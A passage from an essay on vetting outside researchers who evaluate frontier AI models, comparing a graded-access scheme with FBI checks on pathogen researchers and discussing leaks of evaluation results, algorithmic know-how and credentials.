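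The second row is the most likely to fail. An evaluator testing whether a model will help make a nerve agent has to ask it how to make one, so the evaluator's logs would look much like a poisoner's. Blocking exports keeps the full answer on the developer's machine, but a chemist might remember the key step. The developer depends heavily on the person's character here, and a check based on fixed grounds and foreign contacts would probably have passed Ivins.

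Know-how leaks from the third row in the same way. RAND found that what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model's abilities, are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer can keep visitors away from its training code, but researchers who examine a model's inner workings may still infer some of its methods, and more skilled researchers will infer more.

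A thief who steals an honest evaluator's password can reach whatever the evaluator can. Vetting the evaluator more carefully doesn't prevent this, so physical login keys help more.

A graded scheme also leaves AI developers to choose the researchers, as they do now. In the pathogen programme, the FBI decides whether a scientist may have access, but the laboratory decides whose name to submit. If AI developers submitted the names, they could still leave out a critic. If evaluation groups and universities registered their own people, a critic could get approval that way, but the developer could still refuse them access. A lone security researcher would need an organisation to act as the responsible official, and it isn't obvious which one would.

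Developers could adopt most of the scheme by agreement, but not the search of the FBI's files. The FBI checks pathogen researchers because an act of Congress requires it to. President Bush signed that act in June 2002, eight months after the first person died from the anthrax letters.
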